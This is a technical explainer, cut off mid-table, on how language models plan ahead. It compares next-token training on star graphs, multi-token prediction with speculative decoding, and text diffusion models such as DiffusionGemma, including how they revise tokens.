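Star graphs are difficult partly because each prompt describes a new graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had each model memorise a single star graph instead. The models learned its edges one at a time, in both directions, and the first step towards the goal for 75% of the arms. On the remaining arms, they chose the first step with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. They weren't trained on the later steps of any path, so models can sometimes learn the first choice in isolation.

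The explanation seems to be that training places the vectors for nodes on the same arm close together. The model can then choose the first step by finding the neighbour of the start whose vector is closest to the goal's, without tracing the path. A model can't learn these vectors in advance for a graph that first appears in the prompt, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced the original failure in that setting.

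Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained on ordinary text can fail in the same way. In their example, a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to have been a double agent. The writer had to invent the secret before writing the betrayal. In training, a model sees the betrayal and the confession before it predicts the resolution, so it can deduce the resolution without learning that the earlier scenes were written to prepare for it. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect such a model to write arbitrary twists and then force an explanation onto them. They haven't tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs with ordinary text.

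Frydenlund doubts that the failure on star graphs carries over to ordinary text, and there is some reason to agree. In the star-graph task, every problem has the same length and all the difficulty is in predicting one token. Ordinary text requires lookahead at many distances, from choosing "an" before "apple" to preparing a rhyme at the end of a line, so it may supply the shorter problems that a model needs to learn first. But plot twists require lookahead over much longer distances, and texts that contain them are rarer than texts that contain "an apple".

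The failure therefore comes mainly from the training signal and the number of examples required. The architecture can represent the search if the model has enough layers for the length of the arm. In Frydenlund's simplest programs, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to that length, so any fixed model has a limit on how long an arm it can trace before writing the first node. The model could avoid this limit by first writing the path backwards and then copying it out forwards. Models learned to do this easily when Frydenlund trained them on the backward path, but they didn't discover the backward order on their own when they could list the arm's nodes in any order.

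## What does multi-token prediction change?

Next-token training fails on star graphs mainly because it gives the model too little signal for learning the one hard choice. Multi-token prediction (MTP) adds to that signal by also training the model to predict later tokens, in the simplest version without seeing the tokens in between.

### Parallel heads and sequential modules

If the model predicts k tokens from each position, the loss that Gloeckle and colleagues use is

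$$L_k = -\sum_{t} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_i(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where p_i is the prediction of the i-th head. Setting k to 1 gives the ordinary next-token loss. In the fruit example, a perfect first head gives "an" a probability of 0.4 after "She ate". The second head has to predict the word after that without knowing whether "a" or "an" comes first, so the best it can do is give "apple" 0.3. To do even that, the model must already have worked out at "ate" which fruits are likely.

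All the heads in this design read the same vector from a shared stack of layers (the trunk), and each adds one layer of its own. Because the heads work in parallel, their predictions may not fit together. Sampling from the two heads separately would give a mismatched pair, such as "an pear" or "a apple", 48% of the time.

The Chinese company DeepSeek chose a different design for its model DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model predicts the additional tokens one after another, using a chain of modules. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes what goes into each module: the output of the previous step, combined with the vector for the token that comes just before the one to be predicted. A module predicting the fruit therefore already has "an", and can give "apple" its full 0.75. DeepSeek averages the losses of the D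 modules, multiplies the average by a weight λ, and adds it to the next-token loss:

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \frac{\lambda}{D} \sum_{k=1}^{D} L_{\text{MTP}}^{k}$$

The sequential design makes the guesses more coherent, but it brings back teacher forcing. On a star graph, a module predicting the 2 in the path 4, 8, 2, 7 is given the 8, so it can follow the edge from 8 to 2. A parallel second head at the 4 isn't given the 8, so it can't use that shortcut.

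### Dropping the heads or drafting with them

Developers can use the extra predictors in two ways, and only one of them can affect planning.

The first use of multi-token prediction is as a training objective. Since developers drop the extra heads before the model generates text, any benefit must come from what the trunk has learned. To test this, Gloeckle and colleagues took a model pre-trained to predict four tokens, removed its extra heads, and fine-tuned it with next-token prediction on programming-contest problems. It did better than a model trained with next-token prediction throughout, and slightly better than one that kept its extra heads during fine-tuning.

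The second use is drafting. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) had a small, fast model predict the next few tokens and the main model check them. Checking is fast because the main model can score all the predicted tokens in one forward pass, just as it scores every position of a training text at once. A model with extra heads can draft the tokens itself, without a separate small model.

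Suppose the drafter gives a token x probability q(x) and the main model gives it p(x). The procedure works through the guesses from left to right:

1. It keeps a guess x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
2. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).
3. If it keeps every guess, it draws one more token from the main model.

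Suppose the main model gives "an" a probability of 0.4 and "a" 0.6, while the drafter gives "an" 0.7 and "a" 0.3. The drafter proposes "an" too often, so the procedure keeps only four in seven of those guesses, which lowers the probability of "an" to 0.4. It keeps every "a" and replaces every rejected "an" with "a", so the probability of "a" is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Both probabilities then match the main model's exactly.

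This works for any p and q. The chance of getting x from an accepted guess is min(p(x), q(x)). The chance of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens, which is also the number that turns the replacement weights into probabilities. The two cancel, leaving

$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0, p(x) - q(x)) = p(x)$$

So drafting doesn't add any planning. How well the drafter looks ahead affects how often the main model has to run, but not the distribution of texts. Leviathan and colleagues used a table of which word tends to follow which to draft for a translation model with 11 billion parameters. About 20% of the table's guesses were accepted, which made the model about 1.25 times faster. The distribution is guaranteed to stay the same only under the exact acceptance rule, and a looser rule that accepted near misses could change what the model writes.

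If each guess survives with probability α, independently of the others, and the drafter makes γ guesses, one pass of the main model yields on average

$$\frac{1 - \alpha^{\gamma + 1}}{1 - \alpha}$$

tokens. With one guess and α between 0.8 and 0.9, that is 1.8 to 1.9 tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports acceptance in that range for the second token and a speed-up of 1.8 times. Gloeckle and colleagues' four-token model wrote code three times faster, with about 2.5 of every three guesses accepted. Faster writing could help planning indirectly, since a model could write out more reasoning in the same time, but it would still be planning through text.

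Researchers can also use drafting accuracy to study ordinary models. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) observes that left-to-right models already contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one. It describes fine-tuning such models to guess these later tokens, and uses the number of accepted guesses to measure how much of the information is usable. But even if a drafter can extract this information, the model may not have been using it to choose its next token. Ma and Rui found the same problem with probes.

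### Does the extra training help on planning tasks?

Huang and colleagues trained models with parallel heads and used only the first head to generate the answers. On star graphs with two arms of five nodes, predicting one additional token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 training examples.

Their binary trees served as a control because they remove the edge-following shortcut. Multi-token prediction still had an advantage on them, especially with little data or a small model, which suggests that it does more than disable the shortcut. Huang and colleagues caution that there are only finitely many small trees, so a large model with enough data may memorise them. The comparison is therefore more informative when data or model size is limited.

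They also tried two less artificial puzzles. One was 3-SAT, in which the model has to set seven variables to true or false so that 45 logical conditions all hold. The model solved 10.40% of the problems when trained to predict only the next token, 28.17% when trained to predict two tokens, 69.50% with three, and 87.47% with seven. If each variable takes one token in the answer, seven heads cover the whole solution, so the model would have to work out every variable before it writes the first.

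The other puzzle was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose only from 60.27% to 64.93% with seven-token prediction, and barely changed with two-token prediction (60.36%). The small gain may be partly because an arithmetic solution can be much longer than seven tokens, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

### How a second head can teach a backward search

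Huang and colleagues proved how the second head can help on a very small star graph, with two arms of three nodes. Suppose the edges are 4→8, 8→7, 4→9 and 9→3, and the prompt ends with the goal and then the start, "7, 4". The model, which has two layers and two prediction heads, has to write 8 and then 7. At the final 4, the first head has to predict the 8 and the second has to predict the 7.

1. The second head reads directly from the first layer, so its errors correct the first layer without passing through the second. Huang and colleagues call this **gradient decoupling**.
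2. The goal always comes just before the last token of the prompt. The first layer can satisfy the second head by learning to attend to the previous token, so at the final 4 it fetches the 7. It does the same at other positions, so at the 7 in "8→7" it fetches the 8.
3. The second layer learns to take the 7 that the first layer fetched and look for the same number in the list of edges. It finds the 7 in "8→7", where the first layer has already stored the 8.
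4. The first head outputs the 8.

The model has traced one edge backwards from the goal, which Huang and colleagues call **reverse reasoning**. Next-token training could in principle find the same weights, but its signal reaches the first layer only through the second, which initially spreads its attention evenly over all positions. The correct answer, 8, is never the token just before the final 4, so the next-token signal trains the first layer to attend to other positions, away from the link that the backward search needs.

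The proof covers a model much simpler than a real language model. The model has only attention layers, with many of the weights set to zero, and the researchers chose which layer each head reads. In the proof, the first layer is trained to completion using only the second head's loss, then frozen while the second layer is trained. In Gloeckle and colleagues' design, every head reads from the top of the trunk, so no head has a separate connection to the first layer. The circuit in the proof also can't finish the path. After writing 8, it writes 8 again instead of 7, and the training signal that should correct this is vanishingly small.

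Some evidence suggests that larger models do something similar. Huang and colleagues trained a standard eight-layer model on star graphs with five arms of five nodes. With next-token training, it got 97% of the training examples right but only 20% of new ones, the same as guessing among the five arms. With three-token prediction, it got 100% on both. At the hard first choice, the three-token model attended mainly to the goal in its middle layers, while the next-token model attended to the start. That fits a search that begins at the goal, but Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the model would fail with this attention blocked.

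A simpler explanation might apply beyond the proved case. Frydenlund thinks the task becomes learnable because each additional head gives the model a shorter version of the same search. For the path 4, 8, 2, 7, the first head has to trace two edges back from the 7 to find the 8, while the second has to trace only one edge back to find the 2. The shorter search would also explain why one extra token was enough on arms of five nodes, where the second head at the first choice doesn't predict as far as the goal.

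The method isn't reliable even on star graphs. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, trained models on 300,000 examples. On graphs with three arms of length five, a model with two parallel heads reached 59% accuracy and one with four reached 100%. On graphs with five arms of length five, a model with four heads reached 19.5%, no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues' model may have succeeded on a similar graph because it was trained on a million examples, though the two set-ups differed in other ways too.

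DeepSeek's design scored 33.6% on three arms of length five, even when predicting four tokens, as you'd expect if its modules could follow edges from the nodes they receive. But on five arms of length three, it reached 100% when predicting two tokens, while two parallel heads scored only 19.6%. So access to the previous token can't be the whole explanation.

### Planning on a memorised map

Blocksworld is a classic planning test in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one move at a time. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) treats the puzzle as a fixed network that the model can learn during training. Each arrangement of blocks is a node, and the model writes a route between two of them.

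These are the percentages of correct routes with the smallest and largest training sets:

| Training method | 100 paths per length | 500 paths per length |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 45.62 | 77.94 |
| Two tokens, parallel heads | 42.42 | 76.27 |
| Two tokens, DeepSeek's design | 51.32 | 80.23 |
| Two tokens, Zhong and colleagues' best version | 52.84 | 85.70 |

The improvement from 77.94% to 85.70% came from a modified method that uses a six-layer transformer as the extra predictor and gives it the true next token. Ordinary parallel heads did slightly worse than next-token training at every training size.

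Revealing the next token helps here, while hiding it helps on star graphs, probably because the map here is fixed. The model needs to learn which nodes are connected, and when it is given the true next node, it can learn a single connection from the second prediction. On a star graph, following single connections is the easy part.

Zhong and colleagues also explain how a second prediction can help with routes the model has never seen. Suppose the training paths include some from B to the goal, but none that reach that goal through A. If the extra predictor has learned that A connects to B, its training signal can teach the main model that A leads to the goal too. In random networks of 100 nodes, accuracy on the routes that required the most joining of this kind rose from 30.8% to 36.1% with two parallel heads, and to 43.8% with the modified method. Parallel heads were slightly less accurate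 on average across all routes, though, because most routes didn't require such joining.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who measured how much information a prompt's activations contain about later tokens, also compared multi-token with next-token prediction. On their six-node routes, multi-token prediction raised accuracy from 60% to 85%. The multi-token model's prompt activations contained 1.82 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy, compared with 1.45 times for the next-token model. On four-node routes, the multi-token model scored lower on both measures, with 88% accuracy against 92% and a ratio of 6.29 against 7.60. On the artificial grammar, its activations contained information about tokens only slightly further ahead than the next-token model's did.

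Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that there are "no consistent differences" between the two kinds of model. That seems right for their measure of internal planning, but the gain in accuracy on long routes is too large to dismiss. Multi-token prediction seems to help most when next-token training leaves a problem partly unsolved.

### Uneven gains on ordinary text

Gloeckle and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model trained with multi-token prediction solved more coding problems than a comparable next-token model, with 12% more on the HumanEval benchmark and 17% more on MBPP. Small models did worse with multi-token prediction than with next-token prediction.

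A short prediction window worked best. Among models with 7 billion parameters, the score on MBPP rose from 30.0% with next-token training to 33.8% with four tokens, then fell to 30.7% with eight. For models that read bytes instead of tokens, predicting eight bytes worked best, but eight bytes of their data amount to only about three tokens. A model can learn to look further ahead than its window, but a four-token window would not directly reward it for choosing a rhyme eight tokens early.

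The results were weaker on ordinary language. Predicting two tokens left scores on standard multiple-choice tests unchanged, and predicting four lowered them slightly. Both versions improved summaries. In school-level mathematics, two-token prediction helped after 200 billion training tokens but hurt after 500 billion. Zuhri and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter models, and the four-token version scored below the next-token version on seven of nine language benchmarks.

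Part of this gap may come from how both groups compared the models. To keep total parameters equal, they removed one trunk layer for every extra head. They dropped the extra heads after training, so a four-token model generated its answers with three fewer layers than the baseline. A developer who kept the full trunk and used additional parameters for the extra heads during training might see better results.

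Some of the benefits of multi-token prediction in small models may disappear as models get larger. Gloeckle and colleagues tested whether models could complete a two-token name that had already appeared in a story. The smallest models learned this far better with two-token prediction, but the advantage was gone at 100 million parameters. The planning experiments on graphs and puzzles also used small models, so we can't infer from them how much a frontier model would gain.

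### Predicting order or a summary

Zuhri and colleagues think multi-token prediction is too hard an objective. They trained a small model with 16 heads and found that the heads predicting more distant tokens had higher loss and learned more slowly. Often there is no way to know exactly which word will come 16 tokens later.

Their alternative, token order prediction, trains the model to predict only which tokens will appear soon and in what order. Each vocabulary token that appears in the upcoming window has a target score of W − d, where W is the length of the window and d is the distance to the token's next appearance. Other tokens get no score. With a window of four, the targets at "She" in "She ate an apple" are 3 for "ate", 2 for "an" and 1 for "apple". The model learns to match this ranking alongside its usual next-token training.

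With 7 billion parameters, this model beat next-token training on seven of the nine language benchmarks. It also solved every star graph tested, including one with five arms of length five. To rank the nodes at the start of a path, the model has to put the whole route in order, so the training target covers much more than the next few tokens. The method also keeps the trunk at full depth, which may account for some of its advantage over parallel heads.

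The same experiments show that a method that drafts tokens well does not necessarily train a better model. On encyclopedia text, DeepSeek's design produced 3.03 accepted tokens per pass, parallel heads 2.39 and order prediction 1.52. Yet order prediction gave the best scores on most of the language benchmarks.

A model can also avoid guessing exact words by predicting a summary of what comes next. *NITP* (2026) cites *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, a 2025 proposal of this kind by Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues. A summary could cover a much longer stretch of text than four separate heads, because it can leave out unpredictable details of wording.

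### Which models use it?

DeepSeek-V3 uses its multi-token prediction modules to improve training and to draft tokens for faster generation. The technical report presents better training as the main aim and drafting as an additional use. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts more emphasis on speed.

Other developers have adopted the sequential design. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo, Zhipu AI's GLM, Meituan's LongCat and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, and Zuhri and colleagues name inclusionAI's Ling-V2 as another user of multi-token prediction. These lists show that the method is common among Chinese open-weight model families in 2026, but not whether each developer wanted better training, faster output or both. A developer who wants only speed can train a drafter without changing the main model, so having a multi-token prediction module isn't evidence that a model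 plans further ahead.

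## How does a text diffusion model write and revise text?

Text diffusion, unlike multi-token prediction, changes how a model writes. The model learns to refine a whole block at once by repairing text that its developers deliberately damaged.

### Corruption and denoising

Corruption damages a real text by a known amount, and denoising is the model's attempt to recover the original. Google's DiffusionGemma uses uniform corruption, which swaps tokens for random ones from the vocabulary. Under the formula in Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), a position holds its original token, or any particular other token, with these probabilities after corruption:

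$$P(\text{original}) = \kappa_t + \frac{1 - \kappa_t}{V}, \qquad P(\text{a given other token}) = \frac{1 - \kappa_t}{V}$$

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and κ_t is the chance that a token is left uncorrupted. It falls from 1 at t = 0, when the text is clean, to 0 at t = 1, when every token is random. The original token's total probability is slightly higher than κ_t because a random draw can pick it again. Corruption acts on each position independently, so the probability of getting a particular damaged block x_t from a clean block x_0 is the product of the probabilities at all C positions. The technical report calls the block the canvas.

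In training, DiffusionGemma's developers pick t at random and corrupt each token with probability t. At t = 0.25, about 64 of the canvas's 256 tokens become random. "She ate an apple" might turn into "She ate tractor apple". The model then gives every position a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} \log p(x_0^i \mid x_t, z_t, H)$$

where H is the stored context (the prompt and any earlier text) and z_t carries the model's previous predictions, which the section on self-conditioning explains. Nothing in the input marks "tractor" as the random token. The model has to notice that it doesn't belong and work out "an" from the words on both sides.

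The corruption level t controls how much of the answer the model receives as input. Near t = 0 it receives almost all the correct tokens, including ones that come after those it has to predict. At t = 1 it receives none of them and has to predict the block from the context alone, much as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's teacherless training.

To write, the model runs this process in reverse. It starts at t = 1 with random tokens, predicts the clean text, moves part of the way towards that prediction, and repeats.

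### Masked and uniform diffusion

Many diffusion models use masked corruption instead, which replaces tokens with blanks, so "She ate an apple" might become "She ate ___ apple". Dieleman explains that masked corruption always ends in the same state, a block of blanks, while uniform corruption ends with every possible sequence equally likely.

The type of corruption used in training affects whether the model can revise. With masked corruption, every visible token in training is correct, so the model learns to fill blanks but not to find errors. When it writes, the standard procedure never changes a position once it is filled. *Uniform Diffusion Language Models*, an explainer, points out that masked diffusion shares this limitation with left-to-right writing, although it can fill positions in any order. A developer can add a rule that blanks out filled positions again, but the model hasn't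 been trained to choose which ones.

Under uniform corruption, any token might be wrong. In *Why diffusion language models are the future*, Dimitri von Rütte describes the task as spotting mistakes and inconsistencies and finding plausible ways to resolve them. A uniform diffusion model can therefore replace a token it accepted earlier, at least until the canvas is final, whereas a standard masked diffusion model cannot.

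Uniform diffusion may be harder to learn. According to *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), uniform models have worse perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts real text, than masked ones. But researchers can usually compute only a bound on a diffusion model's perplexity, and different kinds of diffusion give different bounds, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The paper also cites results in which uniform models outperform masked ones with better sampling procedures.

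### How DiffusionGemma writes a block

DiffusionGemma writes 256 tokens at a time:

1. The model reads the prompt with ordinary left-to-right attention and stores the keys and values in a cache.
2. The software fills the canvas with 256 random tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000.
3. The model predicts the clean token at every position in one forward pass. Attention runs both ways across the canvas, so the first position can use information from the last. Every position can also read the cache.
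4. The software samples a candidate token for each position. It sharpens the probabilities first, and sharpens them more at later steps (the temperature falls from 0.8 to 0.4).
5. It ranks the positions from most to least certain and keeps the candidates at the top of the ranking, up to a fixed budget of uncertainty.
6. It puts new random tokens in all the other positions.
7. It passes the new canvas to the next denoising step, along with self-conditioning vectors that record the model's predictions for every position.
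8. It repeats steps 3 to 7 until the predictions settle, then outputs the most probable token at each position.

Predictions count as settled when their average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most probable token at every position hasn't changed since the previous step. The software allows at most 48 denoising steps, but the average is about 12. The finished canvas then goes into the cache, where the model can't change it, and a longer answer continues on a new canvas.

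The budget in step 5 is also measured in entropy. A position where the model gives one token 99.9% and another 0.1% has an entropy of about 0.008, and a position split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. With the positions in order of increasing entropy e, the sampler keeps the first k, where k is the largest number for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} e_j \le 0.1$$

If the most certain positions all have an entropy of 0.008, the sampler accepts 13 of them. The sum leaves out the last position accepted, so the sampler always accepts at least one token, however uncertain the model is.

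The sampler can revise tokens because it redoes the ranking at every step. If the model's confidence in a token falls after its neighbours change, the token can drop below the cut-off, and the software then replaces it with a random one. Even a position that stays above the cut-off gets a newly sampled token. No token is locked until the canvas is finished, so the launch post, Google's *DiffusionGemma*, is misleading when it describes the model as "locking in correct tokens".

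The technical report illustrates this with a prompt that asks for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. The left-to-right Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, got −25, and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, but switched to −15 and then to −25 as it developed the reasoning later in the canvas. It finished in five steps, and its final text gave −25 as the only answer. The developers chose this single example, so it shows that such revision can happen, but not how often.

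Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, counted how often DiffusionGemma gave up a token it had accepted. They recorded 600 outputs on tasks that included mathematics, code and factual questions. The sampler withdrew an accepted position 4,524 times, or 7.5 times per output on average, but the median was only two, and 220 outputs had no withdrawals at all. Most outputs therefore involved some revision, though usually not much. The count may be slightly low, because it leaves out positions that stayed accepted while their token changed. (Asaria and colleagues call the model masked, but the technical report specifies uniform corruption.)

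They also found that accepted tokens had an average entropy of 0.002 to 0.012, depending on the task. Such low values are to be expected, because the 0.1 limit applies to the total entropy of all the accepted positions, and 26 tokens with an entropy of 0.004 each would already reach it. They instead took the low values as a sign that the sampler accepts tokens only when the model is far more certain than the limit requires.

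### What self-conditioning adds

Dieleman explains that a standard diffusion model keeps only the canvas between steps, so it may repeat much of the same work each time. When the sampler randomises a position in such a model, it erases both the token there and the model's guess. Self-conditioning preserves these guesses by giving the model its previous predictions as an extra input.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, write the calculation as

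$$S^t = \text{softmax}(\ell^t / \tau_t)\, W_E$$

Here ℓ^t holds the model's raw scores for every token at every position, τ_t is the temperature, and W_E contains the vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result for each position is an average of the token vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of one half to each of "New" and "Los", the average lies halfway between their vectors. A small network transforms this average, and the model adds the output to the vector for the token currently at that position on the canvas.

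A position can therefore contain a random token while its self-conditioning vector still points to "New" or "Los". This lets the model refine an earlier guess instead of starting again. The first denoising step has no earlier guess to use, so the vectors are all zero. To prepare the model for this, Google DeepMind's fine-tuning toolkit leaves the vectors at zero for half of the training examples.

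Dieleman reports that self-conditioning greatly improves text diffusion models that work with continuous vectors, and that researchers still don't know exactly why. In DiffusionGemma, self-conditioning also passes on information that isn't ordinary text, which affects whether people can follow the model's reasoning.

### Why coordination takes several steps

In a single denoising step, the sampler draws each token without knowing what it is drawing at the other positions. Suppose a sentence should name a city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. The correct probabilities are 50% for "New" and 50% for "Los" in the first position, and 50% each for "York" and "Angeles" in the second. If the software samples both positions independently, it gets these results:

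| | York | Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | 25% | 25% |
| **Los** | 25% | 25% |

Half of the results are "New Angeles" or "Los York", even though the model's prediction for each position was perfect. The parallel heads in multi-token prediction have the same problem, so they can draft "an pear".

The software can solve this problem by fixing one word first. If it keeps "New" and leaves the second position open, the model can read "New" at the next step and predict "York" with near certainty. Self-conditioning wouldn't be enough, because its vectors record the even split at each position but not which words go together.

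DiffusionGemma's entropy budget enforces this order. The dependence among k positions is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group, and it can never exceed the sum used in the sampler's rule:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j - H(\text{all } k \text{ positions}) \le \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} e_j$$

This holds because the group is at least as uncertain as its most uncertain member. For the two halves of the city name, both sides equal 0.69, far above the budget of 0.1, so the sampler keeps one half and randomises the other. At the next step the model can reasonably rely on "New", because a random draw would produce that word only about once in 262,000 times.

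The number of steps a text needs therefore depends on how its uncertain parts are linked, as well as on its length. If five unrelated city names of this kind were sampled in one step, all five would be correct only once in 32 attempts. Two steps would be enough in principle, one for the first word of each name and one for the second. DiffusionGemma's sampler would need about six, because a single uncertain word uses up the budget and the rule doesn't take into account that the five choices are unrelated.

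DiffusionGemma finished in two or three steps in its technical report's examples of extracting data into a fixed format and debugging a short program, where the output was mostly predictable. With reasoning switched on, it averaged 9.1 steps per canvas on school-level mathematics and 17.1 on competitive programming.

Mismatched tokens may not be the main source of error in practice, though. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) compared several rules for accepting tokens on the same kind of school mathematics problems. Accepting one token per step instead of several changed accuracy by at most two points. Accepting confident tokens anywhere, instead of only at the left edge of the unfinished text, lowered accuracy by 3 to 46 points, depending on the model. On a harder mathematics test, accepting several tokens at once lowered accuracy by a few points. So a sampler that accepts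 only confident tokens seems to avoid most mismatches, and the order in which it accepts tokens can affect accuracy more than how many it accepts per step.

Continuous diffusion avoids the independence problem in another way. It represents tokens as vectors and adds numerical noise to them, so a model can learn to turn one sample of noise into "New York" and another into "Los Angeles". Since the same noise determines both words, they can match even if the model writes them in a single step. Dieleman notes that this is still hard for models with limited capacity, but he thinks this advantage is probably the main reason continuous methods revived in 2026.

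### Training DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4

Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma from the finished weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, a left-to-right model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for each token. Converting it to a diffusion model took less than 10% as many training tokens as training Gemma 4 did.

The first stage was supervised denoising with the loss given earlier. The model received the correct prompt and earlier canvases and had to repair the current one. Training therefore still used teacher forcing between canvases, although corruption removed some or all of the correct tokens within the current one. Before this stage, the model couldn't denoise text at all. It learned to give direct answers after a moderate amount of training, but written reasoning took much longer because the model often started repeating itself.

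After supervised training, the model wrote well when allowed up to 192 steps, but with a limit of 48 it often fell into loops. Once in a loop, it assigned very high probability to the next repetition, so its entropy fell and the stopping rule ended the process early. The second stage, sampler distillation and reinforcement learning, was meant to both improve the answers and reduce the number of steps. The current version of the model wrote answers using many denoising steps. Training then rewarded good answers and taught the model to match their quality in fewer steps.

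The average score across a science test and a programming test rose by 10 points. The number of tokens produced per forward pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, and outputs became almost half as long. Raising the limit beyond 48 steps no longer helped much.

This stage also made the model's predictions more certain, which reduces the independence problem. If the model assigns "New York" a probability of 95% instead of 50%, sampling the two words independently produces a mismatch 9.5% of the time instead of 50%. Some of the speedup may therefore come from the model having fewer open choices to coordinate, which presumably also makes its writing less varied.

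Each of DiffusionGemma's forward passes over a full canvas takes about 3.2 times as long as one of Gemma 4's single-token passes. When serving one request on an Nvidia H100 chip, DiffusionGemma writes about seven times as fast as Gemma 4 and nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4 with multi-token drafting. Left-to-right models start to regain the advantage in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests, because generating one token at a time for each request already keeps the chip busy.

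DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right, and its weights fit the Gemma 4 architecture without changes. When it writes from left to right, its scores mostly fall between those of its diffusion mode and those of the original Gemma 4.

### Other diffusion models

Researchers first applied diffusion to text in 2021, using discrete tokens. Continuous methods followed in 2022, but Dieleman notes that nearly all new work after 2023 returned to discrete methods. *Simple and effective masked diffusion language models* (2024) showed that a simple form of masked diffusion with a good training recipe performed better than earlier work had suggested.

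In 2025, Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch. Dream, a masked model of similar size from the same year, started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model. DiffusionGemma later started similarly from Gemma 4. The LLaDA series has since reached 100 billion parameters. Nvidia has also released Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, which can write either by diffusion or from left to right.

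Google's Gemini Diffusion and Inception's Mercury models are closed. Mercury 1 came out in June 2025, and Mercury 2 followed in February 2026 (The Decoder, *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*). Inception's chief executive announced Mercury 2.5 in September (Ermon, *Introducing Mercury 2.5*).

The newest release, Mercury 3, came out in October 2026. According to iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3*, it writes 1,068 tokens per second, accepts up to a million tokens of context, and is more than 40 times the size of Mercury 1. Inception also says it beats several small, fast left-to-right models on agent tests, but TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* cautions that these results come from the company. Because the weights are closed, outside researchers can't count Mercury's revisions as Asaria and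 colleagues did for DiffusionGemma.

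## Do diffusion models look further ahead, or work in an easier order?

A left-to-right model has to write the first step of an answer before any other step, but a diffusion model can leave that position open until it has filled in the rest. So if a diffusion model does well on a planning task, it may have worked out where its first step would lead, or it may have written the later steps first, which would have made the first step easy.

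### Filling in the path from the goal

Trainin and colleagues used star graphs to test which of these happens. They built a left-to-right model and a masked diffusion model from the same 12-layer transformer, with about 21 million parameters each, and trained both to predict the graph description as well as the path. They counted how many examples each model needed before it got more than 95% of paths entirely right in ten consecutive checks.

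The left-to-right model fell further behind as the graphs grew, and this also happened with smaller and larger models.

The researchers also recorded the order in which the diffusion model filled in the path. At each step the software filled the position where the model's best guess had the highest score. For the earlier example, 4, 8, 2, 7, the model copies the 7 from the prompt into the last position, then fills in the 2 and the 8 by following single edges backwards. It never has to choose between the three arms, because the 2 is already there when it fills in the 8. The diffusion model used this reverse-order decoding on every size of star graph that they plotted.

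The training curves fit this account. The left-to-right models' accuracy rose in two jumps, and they seem to learn to follow single edges at the first. Following single edges is enough for a model that fills in the path backwards, and the diffusion models' accuracy rose in a single jump at the same point as that first one.

The two models also represented the graph differently. In the left-to-right model, the activations grouped nodes by their distance from the start through most of the layers. In the diffusion model, that grouping faded early, while information about each node's number lasted longer. Mamba, a left-to-right model with a different architecture, had a clearer grouping than the left-to-right transformer in many layers. It still needed more examples than the diffusion model, so a clear grouping evidently doesn't make up for having to write the first step first.

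### Taking the easy order away

Trainin and colleagues then changed the task so that both models faced the same difficulty. In one version, both learned to write the path backwards, so the left-to-right model also worked in the easy direction. In another, both had to predict only the first node after the start, so the diffusion model couldn't write the later nodes first. In the third, the prompt included the first two nodes, which removed the hard choice. The two models needed similar numbers of examples in all three versions.

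The version with only the first node is the most informative. The diffusion model couldn't choose its own order there, and it was no better at searching the graph, even though its attention runs in both directions. But this version also removed the training signal from the later nodes, which can teach a model shorter versions of the search. A cleaner test would train the diffusion model on whole paths and then force it to fill in the first node first.

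To check that the model hadn't simply learned to work from right to left, the researchers built a two-sided star, which has one junction near the start and another near the goal, so that working from either end involves a hard choice. The prompt includes a node in the middle of the path, and the route outwards from that node is fully determined. The diffusion model learned this task perfectly, filling in the path from the middle towards both ends. The order in which it works therefore depends on the problem, although here the prompt included the best starting point.

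Reverse-order decoding needs many small steps. On paths of 20 nodes with two arms, Trainin and colleagues increased the number of positions that the software filled at once:

| Positions filled per step | Average accuracy per position | Accuracy at the hardest positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.999 |
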